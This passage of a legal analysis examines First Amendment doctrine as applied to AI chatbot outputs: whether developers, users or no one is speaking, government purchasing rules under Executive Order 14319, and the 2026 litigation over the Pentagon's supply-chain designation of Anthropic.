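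But listeners' rights sometimes favor the government. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld rules that required broadcasters to cover public issues fairly, saying that viewers' and listeners' rights mattered more than broadcasters'. The Court stressed that radio frequencies were scarce, which is not true of chatbots. Still, a government that required models to present both sides could claim to be giving users more information. The best reply is Kagan's, that the state may not rearrange a private speaker's message, but it depends on the developer's rights.

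### The case that nobody is speaking

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The model has no rights. Users do not express the answers to their questions, just as they would not if they asked a person. The developer does not express the answers either, because its system can produce almost any idea, including ideas that nobody at the company has had or would endorse. Salib thinks video games are different because their makers design them to convey something in particular.

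Salib mainly worries that if courts gave AI output full protection, they might strike down laws meant to prevent serious harm. He writes that the consequences "could be dire". He would keep some protection but have courts use the weaker tests that apply to laws about tools for speech, such as loudspeakers. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, went further in a brief in *Garcia*. It argued that models generate text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose, and that free-speech law should follow copyright law, which does not protect works without a human author.

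Salib's description fits a model before post-training better than it fits a finished product. Liu and colleagues could set the share of Democratic answers at almost any level, and a company that did the same on purpose would surely be trying to convey something, even if it had not foreseen any particular sentence. The publisher of a partisan newspaper does not foresee every sentence either. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* therefore seems closer to the truth in treating a model's text as amplified human speech, at least where the developer intended the message.

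A value requirement could fail even the weaker tests. A city can limit the volume of loudspeakers, but it cannot allow only those that carry one party's speeches. In *Moody*, Kagan assumed for the sake of argument that a less strict test applied, and Texas's law still failed it because the law aimed to change which opinions people saw. Salib could answer that a law about AI output doesn't suppress anyone's opinion, but that answer is less convincing when legislators pass the law because they dislike the opinions the output expresses.

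Some participants in the debate take a middle position. At a September panel held by NetCaucus (2026), Megan Iorio of EPIC said that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, but that not everything is speech. She also said that officials who want to control what viewpoints people see are probably the largest First Amendment danger in this area. EPIC reads *Moody* narrowly, so its concern about value requirements does not come from general sympathy for technology companies.

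### A deliberate value and an accidental lean

Suppose two companies' chatbots tend to favour more immigration. The first company chose training examples to produce this lean and announced that it had done so. The second used a popular set of examples meant to teach a model to follow instructions, and the lean was a side effect, like those Bhatia and colleagues measured. A new law requires both companies to make their chatbots neutral on immigration.

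If courts protect the developer as an editor, the first company has a strong case and the second has a weak one, because the second never made a choice about immigration. Its case might improve if it discovered the lean and decided to keep it. Kagan wrote that letting nearly everything through is as much an editorial choice as letting little through, but the platforms in *Moody* had at least written and enforced standards. A court might have to read a company's internal documents to learn what it intended. Developers would then have a reason to describe their models' leans as deliberate, even though their customers, including agencies, want to hear the opposite.

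On this view, developers have a stronger free-speech claim over the judgments they encode intentionally than over a model's accidental leans. That is awkward for Executive Order 14319, which forbids developers to "intentionally encode" ideological judgments but leaves accidental leans alone.

If courts protect users, the two chatbots are in the same position, because their users receive the same answers. Courts would not have to investigate anyone's intentions. But a user's right seems to cover mistakes as well as opinions. If a model gave the wrong dose for a medicine because of a flaw in its training data, an order to correct it would also change what users could read. Courts would need some way to allow that correction without letting officials change the opinions a model expresses about immigration.

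Salib would also treat the two chatbots alike, because he thinks neither company speaks through its model's answers. The chatbot with the deliberate lean is the harder case for his view, because its company does have a message and uses training to deliver it.

### Which requirements raise a speech question

The three views give different results for different kinds of requirement. The table assumes a law that binds private developers, because other doctrines apply when the government is the customer.

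| Requirement | Developer as editor | User's right to receive | Nobody is speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model must not express a particular opinion | Yes, if the developer chose to allow or encourage it | Yes | Only under the weaker tests |
| A developer must remove a lean it did not intend | Doubtful, unless the law dictates the new answer | Yes, if users lose answers they could otherwise get | Only under the weaker tests |
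| A model must present both sides | Yes, if it overrides the developer's choices | Uncertain, because users may gain information | Only under the weaker tests |
| An app must let users report harmful answers | Probably not | Probably not | No |

The last row depends on a distinction Conway made in *Garcia*. She let Garcia's product-liability claims go ahead where they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, rather than the ideas it expressed. Goldman thinks this distinction is illusory because an app's design is part of its developer's expression, though a reporting button does not seem to express an opinion.

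Version C of the hypothetical rule, which bars models from presenting systemic racism as established fact, belongs in the first row, as does a ban on presenting its absence as established fact. A developer with a written policy on the subject could challenge either law in its own name and, under Conway's reasoning, could also assert its users' rights. To avoid the speech question entirely, a government would have to persuade the court that neither the company nor its users have any free-speech interest in the model's answer, which even Salib does not argue.

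## May a government choose the viewpoint of a model it buys?

A law that told every developer what its chatbot may say about racism would be hard to defend under *Moody*. An agency that buys a chatbot for its own use is in a better position because it is choosing what to buy, as any customer does. Version A of the hypothetical rule, in which an agency's contract bars its own chatbot from presenting systemic racism as established fact, depends on this difference. Version B, in which the contract also covers the product the vendor sells to the public, is much harder to defend as a customer's choice.

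### The government's argument

No company has a right to a federal contract, and an agency has to prefer some products to others. If it commissions a training manual on employment law, it can tell the writer which view of the law to take and reject a draft that takes another. A chatbot that answers the staff's questions about employment law does much the same job, so the agency should arguably have as much say over it.

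The government can also argue that the chatbot's answers are government speech, which need not be neutral. A health department, for example, can campaign against smoking without also presenting the case for it. Edwards (2025), in *Federal Funding Restrictions, Academic Research, and the First Amendment*, quotes the Court's explanation that the Constitution relies "first and foremost on the ballot box" to check the government when it speaks.

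Governments also speak through people they pay. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), doctors and clinics that received federal money for family planning challenged a rule that stopped them from counselling patients about abortion within the funded project. The Court upheld the rule by five votes to four, because the government had only declined to pay for that advice and the clinics could still give it outside the project. The Court later explained *Rust* as a case about the government's own message, and said that when officials pay private speakers to deliver a message, they can make sure the speakers do not garble it. On this reasoning, the vendor of an agency's chatbot is helping the agency speak, and the agency can decide what the chatbot tells people about systemic racism.

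If this argument lets one administration forbid its chatbots to present systemic racism as established fact, it equally lets the next administration require them to do so.

On a Lawfare podcast, Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta's *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein said that Executive Order 14319 is "pretty clearly" on the government-speech side of the line, because it covers only the models that agencies buy and leaves a company free to sell "WokeGPT" to everyone else. In an article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, he concludes that the order is "likely constitutional". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also considers a First Amendment conflict unlikely, because the order does not directly regulate how companies make or use models.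 It still dislikes the order because it thinks the government should stay out of decisions about speech.

### Who is speaking when an agency's chatbot answers?

The government-speech argument works only if the chatbot's answers are the agency's speech. The Supreme Court has distinguished government speech from private speech in four cases, which concerned a park, a licence plate, a trademark and a flagpole.

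In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), a Utah city had accepted a donated Ten Commandments monument for a public park but refused one from Summum, a small religious group. The Court held that permanent monuments in a city park are the city's speech, even when private donors pay for them, so the city could choose which ones to accept. In *Walker v. Texas Division, Sons of Confederate Veterans* (2015), Texas had rejected a licence plate showing the Confederate flag. Private groups designed many of the state's specialty plates, but Texas issued them and approved each design. Five justices held that the plates were government speech.

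The government lost the next two cases. The trademark office had refused to register the name of The Slants, an Asian-American rock band, under a ban on marks that disparage people. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Court held that a registered trademark is private speech, because the office does not write the marks and registers many that contradict each other. If trademarks were government speech, the Court wrote, the government would be "babbling prodigiously and incoherently". It also warned that officials could silence views they disliked by putting a seal of approval on private speech and calling it their own. In the second case, Boston had let private groups raise flags outside city hall hundreds of times without refusing any, then turned away a Christian flag. The Court held in *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022) that the city had not controlled the flags enough to claim them as its own message.

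Under *Shurtleff*, courts weigh three factors together: the history of the kind of expression, who the public is likely to think is speaking, and how far the government has actively controlled the content.

Suppose a tax agency's website has a chatbot that explains deductions under the agency's name and seal. History favours the government, because agencies have long published leaflets and given telephone staff scripts to read. Visitors will assume that the agency is speaking unless a notice tells them that the answers do not represent its position. The agency's case is weakest on control, because nobody there reads an answer before the user sees it, and the model may give different answers to the same question worded differently, a little like the contradictory trademarks in *Tam*. The agency can reply that it controls the chatbot through the contract, the system prompt and its own tests.

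That reply depends on the agency using those controls. Vought's memorandum does not direct agencies to repeat vendors' tests, and GSA's final clause requires only reasonable efforts. An agency that adopts such terms but never checks the vendor's answers looks rather like Boston in the flagpole case. The softer purchasing rules are therefore weaker evidence that the government controls the message, although they give a vendor less to object to.

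The agency's claim to be the speaker is compatible with a developer's claim to be an editor. A speechwriter may publish her political opinions under her own name, but a speech she writes for a minister is the minister's. Likewise, the same model could produce the developer's speech in its public app and the agency's speech on a government website.

Many government uses of a model are not speech to the public, such as when an analyst uses one to summarise incident reports or a lawyer uses one to find the weak points in a brief. For these uses, the agency can rely on the simpler argument that it is choosing a tool. Rozenshtein treats it as a corollary of government speech that the government need not be neutral between viewpoints when it buys something for its own use. An agency library, for example, can subscribe to one magazine and not another without claiming either as the agency's own speech.

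### Conditions that reach outside the contract

A vendor could reply that a neutrality clause is an unconstitutional condition. A condition can be unconstitutional even if the government was free to refuse the benefit. The vendor's ability to turn down the contract therefore doesn't by itself make the clause constitutional, though courts give it some weight.

*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) concerned money that Congress had offered to organisations fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on the condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of the groups worked with prostitutes and did not want to take that position. The Supreme Court struck down the condition as applied to them. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that specify the activities the government wants to pay for from those that use the money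 as leverage over speech "outside the contours of the program itself". The government could decide how the groups spent its money but could not make them profess its beliefs as their own.

Version A is on the permitted side of Roberts's line because the clause describes the chatbot the agency is paying for. Version B is on the forbidden side because the agency is not buying the public product. The government might reply that money is fungible, so paying for the agency's chatbot helps the company produce a biased one for everybody else. Rozenshtein notes that the government has made this argument in funding cases and that the courts have "sort of held the line". If courts accepted the argument, the government could attach conditions to almost anything a contractor does.

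The government has a better argument for examining a company's public product than for controlling it. If the company's public chatbot keeps getting historical facts wrong, a buyer can reasonably suspect that the government version will too, and checking the public one is ordinary caution. But if the agency's own version already meets the specification, requiring the company to change the public one is hard to explain as part of a purchase.

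*Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001) shows that a condition can be unconstitutional even if it restricts only the funded activity. Congress paid for lawyers to represent poor people in disputes over welfare benefits but barred the lawyers from challenging existing welfare law. The Supreme Court struck down the restriction, distinguishing *Rust* because the lawyers were speaking for their clients, not for the government. Edwards suggests reading the case alongside *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), in which a university paid for student publications but refused to pay for a Christian one. When the government funds private speech in general, without selecting the best applicants, it may not exclude viewpoints.

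*Velazquez* does not apply to most agency chatbots, because they serve the agency. But suppose a federal programme gave poor litigants an AI model to help them write to the courts, and the contract barred the model from arguing that a law was racially discriminatory. The model would be speaking for the litigants, as the welfare lawyers did. Version A would be very hard to defend in that case, even though the government had paid for the model and the clause applied to no other product.

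A vendor might also object that nobody can tell what "ideological neutrality" requires. EPIC (2026) reports that it and three other groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, told GSA in August that the undefined principles would give officials wide discretion to decide which models complied. GSA later dropped most of this language, but it remains in the order. *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) is an obstacle to a constitutional challenge on this ground. Congress had told the arts agency to consider "general standards of decency and respect" for Americans' diverse beliefs in awarding grants. These words are about as vague as "ideological dogmas", but the Court upheld the law on its face. It reasoned that vagueness does less constitutional harm when the government acts as a patron than when it punishes people, and that an agency cannot judge artistic merit without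 looking at content.

*Finley* does not fully settle the question for AI contracts. The arts agency only had to consider decency when choosing between applicants, while a vendor that breaches a neutrality clause can lose a contract it already has and have to pay to remove its model. But agencies also have to judge quality when they choose software, and a court is unlikely to demand more precision from them than from an arts panel.

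These distinctions leave much room for argument. Roberts admitted that his line is "hardly clear", and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Funding and the First Amendment* calls the doctrine "confusing and even incoherent".

### One model for two customers

The order applies its principles to the model an agency buys. If the agency buys access to the same model everyone else uses, a change made for the agency also changes the answers everyone else gets. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) gives the example of a student who uses ChatGPT to research climate change. The student would probably get answers similar to those an Environmental Protection Agency employee gets while evaluating grant applications.

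Several of the order's critics rely on this problem. EFF (2025) accepts that the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its views, but argues that it may not use this power "to influence what services and information are available to the public". According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly argued that the government's spending power does not allow it to control what contractors say outside the contract. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to six AI companies on the day Trump signed the order and urged them to fight it. According to his office's *Markey says Trump’s AI Action Plan and Executive Order are “factually baseless”* (2025), he argues that companies with federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars will have a strong financial incentive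 to keep their chatbots from upsetting the administration. He considers this an interference with private speech even if the complaints of left-wing bias are accurate.

Rozenshtein doubts that the effect on the public will be large, because a developer can easily give the government its own system prompt and leave the public's alone. He also thinks removing DEI during a model's basic training would be very difficult, because developers train models on more or less the whole internet and have limited control over that stage. He concedes that if the purchasing rules changed how models respond to ordinary users on a large scale, someone could base a First Amendment argument on those effects.

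His technical point is right about pre-training but leaves out most of post-training, where developers have much finer control, as Liu and colleagues showed with political questions. Renée DiResta of Georgetown University, the other guest on the podcast, said post-training was where she had seen people raise First Amendment concerns. But a developer can also use fine-tuning to serve the two customers separately, with one copy for the government and another for the public, though it then has to test and update both.

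Offering separate versions resolves most of the legal objection. In *Rust*, the clinics could still discuss abortion in a separate project at their own expense, and the Court thought this was enough. In the prostitution case, the government suggested that an organisation could express its real views through an affiliate, but the Court rejected the condition anyway, saying that a group could profess one belief and sponsor another only "at the price of evident hypocrisy". A vendor with two versions avoids this problem because it does not have to endorse the government's version, just as a printer does not have to endorse the leaflets it prints for an agency.

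Whether a company can practically keep its government version separate from its public product depends on the contract. A system prompt may be enough to satisfy a rule about answers on a few subjects. A rule that covers training data, as the June draft of GSA's clause did, could require training a second model from scratch. Only a few companies could afford this, and the others would have to change their public product or lose the sale.

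If a vendor changes its public product to save money, a court would still have to decide whether the government is responsible. Large customers often influence products, and a side effect of an ordinary specification probably does not violate the First Amendment. But in *Finley*, the Court left room for a challenge if the government used its funding coercively, or to "drive certain ideas or viewpoints from the marketplace". Edwards thinks nobody knows exactly what would meet that standard. Justice Antonin Scalia suggested that refusing money is not coercive when the speaker can find money elsewhere, and the large AI developers have many other customers. Brennan notes that the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025 were worth up to $200 million each and could lead to bigger ones. Agreements of that size would be a strong incentive for most companies, but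 courts would not necessarily call them coercive.

A challenger would do better to show that officials wanted the public product to change. The White House's *AI Action Plan*, released with the order, gives some support for this. As Axios quotes it, the plan recommended that the government contract only with developers that make sure "their systems are objective and free from top-down ideological bias". That phrase covers a developer's systems in general, so it reads more like version B. The order is narrower, and a court would normally give it more weight than the plan. If an official threatened to cancel a contract because the vendor's public chatbot had given an offensive answer, the vendor would have a much stronger case for both retaliation and an unconstitutional condition.

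### Does it matter that the order names DEI?

The order's only example of an ideological dogma is DEI. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the order is not neutral because it rules out some left-leaning views and no right-leaning ones, according to a *Washington Post* story that Jewish World Review reprinted. He expected officials to treat any information about transgender care as "woke", which he called "inherently a point of view". He also saw a risk of a First Amendment challenge, depending on how agencies carried out the order. David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped design it, gave Jain's criticism some support when he told reporters that "really DEI is the main one".

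The text also supports a more even-handed reading. It presents DEI as an example, after the words "such as", and its ban on intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" applies to the right as much as the left. Rozenshtein observes that the order attacks DEI at length in its opening section but never defines it in its definitions section. He suspects that different people wrote the preamble and the operative provisions, and that the preamble was meant for a political audience.

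A court that applied the usual test would probably still find viewpoint discrimination. The order specifically forbids slanting answers "in favor of" DEI, but only its general wording would cover a model that slanted them against DEI. Removing the DEI example might not solve the problem. In *Tam*, the government argued that its rule was even-handed because it barred insults to every group, but the justices replied that giving offence is itself a viewpoint. In *Rosenberger*, the university had excluded atheist as well as religious perspectives, and the Court still called it viewpoint discrimination. A ban on all "ideological judgments" could fail for the same reason if it applied to private speech.

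But the Constitution forbids viewpoint discrimination only against private speech. When a chatbot speaks for an agency, the agency may favor one viewpoint, so naming DEI does not make version A unconstitutional. Naming DEI matters a great deal in version B, because the government would struggle to defend a viewpoint-based condition on a company's public product. If one model serves both the government and the public, naming DEI could also be evidence that officials meant to drive particular ideas out of the market.

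### What courts have done with similar orders

No publicly known court ruling addresses whether Executive Order 14319 violates the First Amendment. Rozenshtein doubts that any large AI company will want to sue a government it hopes to sell to. The closest guide is a set of lawsuits over three January 2025 executive orders on DEI and "gender ideology", in which Trump told agencies to end certain grants and contracts.

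In *National Urban League v. Trump*, three nonprofit organisations asked Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to block eight provisions of those orders. He refused in May 2025, finding that the organisations probably lacked standing to challenge four of the provisions because the president's instructions to his subordinates had not concretely harmed them. Three other provisions told agencies to stop funding "equity-related" work or the promotion of gender ideology. Kelly imagined an organisation with four federal grants, only one of which paid for advocacy on transgender athletes. The agency could end that grant, but the orders gave it no reason to end the other three. The provisions therefore restricted only the funded programme, as in *Rust*.

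The remaining provision required contractors and grant recipients to certify that they ran no DEI programmes that violated federal anti-discrimination law, including programmes they paid for themselves. The government admitted that this covered conduct outside the funded work. Kelly upheld it anyway, because nobody has a First Amendment right to break anti-discrimination law.

His reasoning helps the government in version A and hurts it in version B. A clause about the agency's own chatbot is like the provisions on funded work. A clause about the vendor's public chatbot is like the certification, but the certification survived because it concerned conduct that federal law already prohibits. No general federal law prohibits a chatbot from presenting systemic racism as established fact, so the government would be asking the company to give up something it is otherwise free to do.

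The organisations also told Kelly about officials who seemed to have ignored the limits in the orders. They alleged that one agency had told the AIDS Foundation of Chicago to remove certain words from all its publications, not just the federally funded ones. The housing department had cancelled another group's funding over "key words" on its website or LinkedIn profile. Kelly thought the evidence unclear, and said that a few such cases were not enough to invalidate a whole order. Like NetChoice in *Moody*, the organisations had brought a facial challenge, which attacks the rules as a whole, so they had to show that the unlawful applications substantially outweighed the lawful ones. An AI vendor would do better to wait for a particular demand and challenge it. It would need to keep the contract, the official's messages and a record of what it changed.

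Judges have disagreed about parts of these orders. A federal judge in Maryland blocked several provisions in February 2025, but the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, suspended his injunction in March and vacated it on 6 February 2026. K-12 Dive reports that the appeals judges found that the challengers lacked standing to challenge one provision and were unlikely to succeed against the rest. According to Law and the Workplace (2026), the challengers had not met the demanding standard for striking the provisions down on their face. The case went back to the trial court. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Anti-DEI Orders to Proceed as Appeals Court Ends Block* reports that the challengers' lawyers stressed that the ruling did not settle the merits.

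A judge in Illinois disagreed with Kelly about the certification and held in April 2025 that it probably violated the First Amendment, because the government would not explain which DEI programmes it considered illegal. Another judge, in Rhode Island, relied on *Finley*'s warning about coercion to rule against the arts agency's grant restrictions. Edwards thinks most challenges to the terms of new research grants will still be an "uphill battle". Challenges to purchasing terms should be even harder, because an agency usually buys a chatbot for its own use, whereas an arts grant pays for an artist's own expression.

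### What employees and the public can claim

Whatever the vendor decides, the people who use an agency's chatbot might have claims of their own, but federal employees' claims are weak. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. An employee who uses a chatbot to draft an agency report is doing the agency's work and has no evident right to a chatbot with a different viewpoint. In *Urofsky v. Gilmore* (2000), the Fourth Circuit even upheld a Virginia law that barred state employees, including professors, from viewing sexually explicit material on state computers without permission. An employee can still criticise the chatbot as a citizen or use another one at home.

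Someone who asks a question on an agency's website is listening to the government. The right to receive information, as in *Lamont*, protects people against officials who block someone else's message, but it does not let a listener demand that the government say something different. Even a plainly wrong answer may give the user little legal recourse. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired worker lost six months of disability payments after relying on mistaken advice from federal staff, and the Court held that the advice could not entitle him to money that the law did not allow.

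Users have a better claim when the government gives them a model to use for their own purposes. Suppose a public university gives every student an account with a general chatbot, and the contract bars the chatbot from helping with essays arguing that systemic racism exists. The students' essays are not the university's speech, and the restriction applies to only one side of a debate. *Velazquez* and *Rosenberger* would both support the students. The university would answer that it is only choosing a product, as a library chooses books.

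The law on libraries is unsettled and could help either side. In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court let Congress require pornography filters in libraries that accepted federal internet subsidies. Four justices compared filtering to choosing books. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result in a separate opinion, relied on adults' ability to ask a librarian to turn the filter off. A student who can freely open another chatbot has lost less than a library patron with no other internet access, and a court might well think the burden too small to matter. In *Little v. Llano County* (2025), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi went further and held that library patrons cannot use the right to receive information to challenge the removal of books. If other courts extend that reasoning to chatbots, students would have to show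 that the restriction burdens what they write and not only what they can read.

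## May a government punish a developer for the limits it builds in?

The law on government purchasing gives an agency wide freedom to buy a different model if it dislikes the limits on a vendor's model. But officials can also bar the vendor from unrelated work, call it a threat to national security or press its other customers to leave. A vendor that has criticised the government can then argue that officials are punishing it for what it said.

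### When losing a contract is a punishment

To win a retaliation claim, a plaintiff must show that the First Amendment protects its speech, that the government did something harmful enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the government to do it. Causation is usually the hardest to prove, because officials often have a legitimate reason as well as a retaliatory one. In many courts, once the plaintiff shows that speech was a substantial motive, the government has to show that it would have acted the same way without it.

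Two Supreme Court cases of 1996 extended this protection to government contractors. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, the commissioners of a Kansas county voted to end the contract of Keen Umbehr, a rubbish hauler who often criticised them. They did not need a reason to end the contract, but the Court held that they could not end it because of his criticism. It told lower courts to weigh a contractor's interest in speaking on public matters against the government's interest in running its services well, as they already did for public employees. The Court left open whether a company only bidding for a contract can make the same claim, which could matter to an AI developer that has never sold to the government.

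In *O'Hare Truck Service v. Northlake*, an Illinois city removed a company from its list of towing contractors after the owner refused to give money to the mayor's campaign and supported his opponent. The Supreme Court ruled that the company could sue. A city may drop a towing company for slow service or high prices, but not for its owner's politics.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) dealt with government pressure through third parties. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's chief financial regulator had offered to be lenient about an insurer's legal violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. A regulator may criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law, but may not threaten enforcement to make insurers punish the group for its views. An appeals court later held that the regulator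 was immune from paying damages, which limited the victory's practical value for the NRA.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The main test of these rules for AI is a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in northern California, set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

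US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The agencies' terms were looser than the public's and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had written these limits into the contract and had not built them into the model. It had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

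In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

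The dispute came to a head in late February:

- **24 February.** Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.
- **26 February.** Amodei refused in a public statement, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
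- **27 February.** President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".
- **3 March.** Hegseth signed the formal designation. It relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

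Hegseth's threats are hard to reconcile, because invoking the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

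### Two statutes and two rulings

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against the company 2–1. The courts were reviewing different actions under different laws, so the second ruling did not overturn the first.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a law on Pentagon purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
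| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Actions under review | The section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The exclusion under the 2018 act |
| Main cause, as the court saw it | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
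| Result | Anthropic won | The exclusion stands |

Lin stressed that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". If it had simply stopped buying Claude, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case. But Trump's ban covered agencies with no military role, and Hegseth's order covered private business unrelated to defence. The government conceded that no statute authorised the order to contractors. Lin decided that the balancing test from *Umbehr* did not apply, because officials were using the state's power to punish, not just managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would win under that test too.

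Lin used *Vullo* to answer the government's claim that a contract dispute involves no speech. In that case, the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument that officials who target a group's business relationships regulate only "nonexpressive activity". At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether it could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president. The lawyer would not answer yes or no, although *Umbehr* had settled the question thirty years earlier.

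The D.C. Circuit accepted the first two parts of Anthropic's retaliation claim. In the part of his opinion that Reason reprints, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the First Amendment "squarely protects" the company's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion plainly harmed it. But he found "no causal connection between the two". Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it a large contract in July 2025. When Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating, and it excluded the company only after he refused the term.

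Katsas's history is accurate but less decisive than he suggests. The two prohibitions were as old as the advocacy, and the Pentagon had worked under them for two years, during which it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance. Neither the advocacy nor the prohibitions alone explain why officials turned against the company in February. The timing doesn't explain it either, because in his statement of 26 February Amodei both refused the term and publicly criticized it.

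The officials' own words support both readings. Lin took the accusation that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military to mean that it had applied public pressure, but this is open to doubt because Trump's post went on to complain about the company's terms of service. Her better evidence is Michael's memorandum, which says that the risk rose both when Anthropic insisted on its restrictions and when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". This is a typical case of mixed motives, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. Lin required the government to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and found that it had not done so. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

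Lin also relied on the government's statement during the case that it worried Anthropic might secretly train its "moral and policy judgments" into a future model, whatever the contract said. If that was the worry, accepting the "all lawful uses" term would not have removed the risk, and Anthropic's refusal alone cannot explain the designation. The government could answer that it lost trust in the company because of the refusal.

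The measures before the two courts also differed in severity. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing, roughly, a buyer's decision to remove a product from its own systems, and a refused contract term might well lead to that. Such a refusal is a poor explanation for the measure before the other court, which told every defence contractor to stop all business with the seller. The courts' results are therefore easier to reconcile than their accounts of the officials' motives.

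### The dissent and the appeals

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented without reaching the First Amendment question, because she thought the 2018 act did not cover Anthropic's conduct. The act lists people who "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning, so the act can cover a company that has no bad motive. Henderson read the word alongside the others in the list and limited it to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, argues that the majority turned a protection against foreign spying into a way of coercing vendors.

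The majority's reading could affect almost every AI developer. Anthropic told the court that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". But all developers shape their models through training, and almost all train them to refuse some requests. If a refusal "denies" a function, ordinary post-training could count as manipulation. The main remaining limit is that officials must find a national security risk, and the majority gave the Pentagon considerable deference on that.

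The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, but held that they did not control a case under the 2018 act. For now, Lin's decision protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and with private companies that also supply the military, while the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

Neither ruling is likely to be final. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's ruling. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases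 since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. The government had already appealed against Lin's March preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026), the Justice Department did not immediately say whether it would appeal against her August decision.

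### Speech, conduct or a bargaining position?

Neither court decided whether a limit on a model is itself speech. Judge Lin protected Anthropic's public and private statements about its limits, and expressly left the company's viewpoint-discrimination argument undecided. The D.C. Circuit treated the limits as contract terms.

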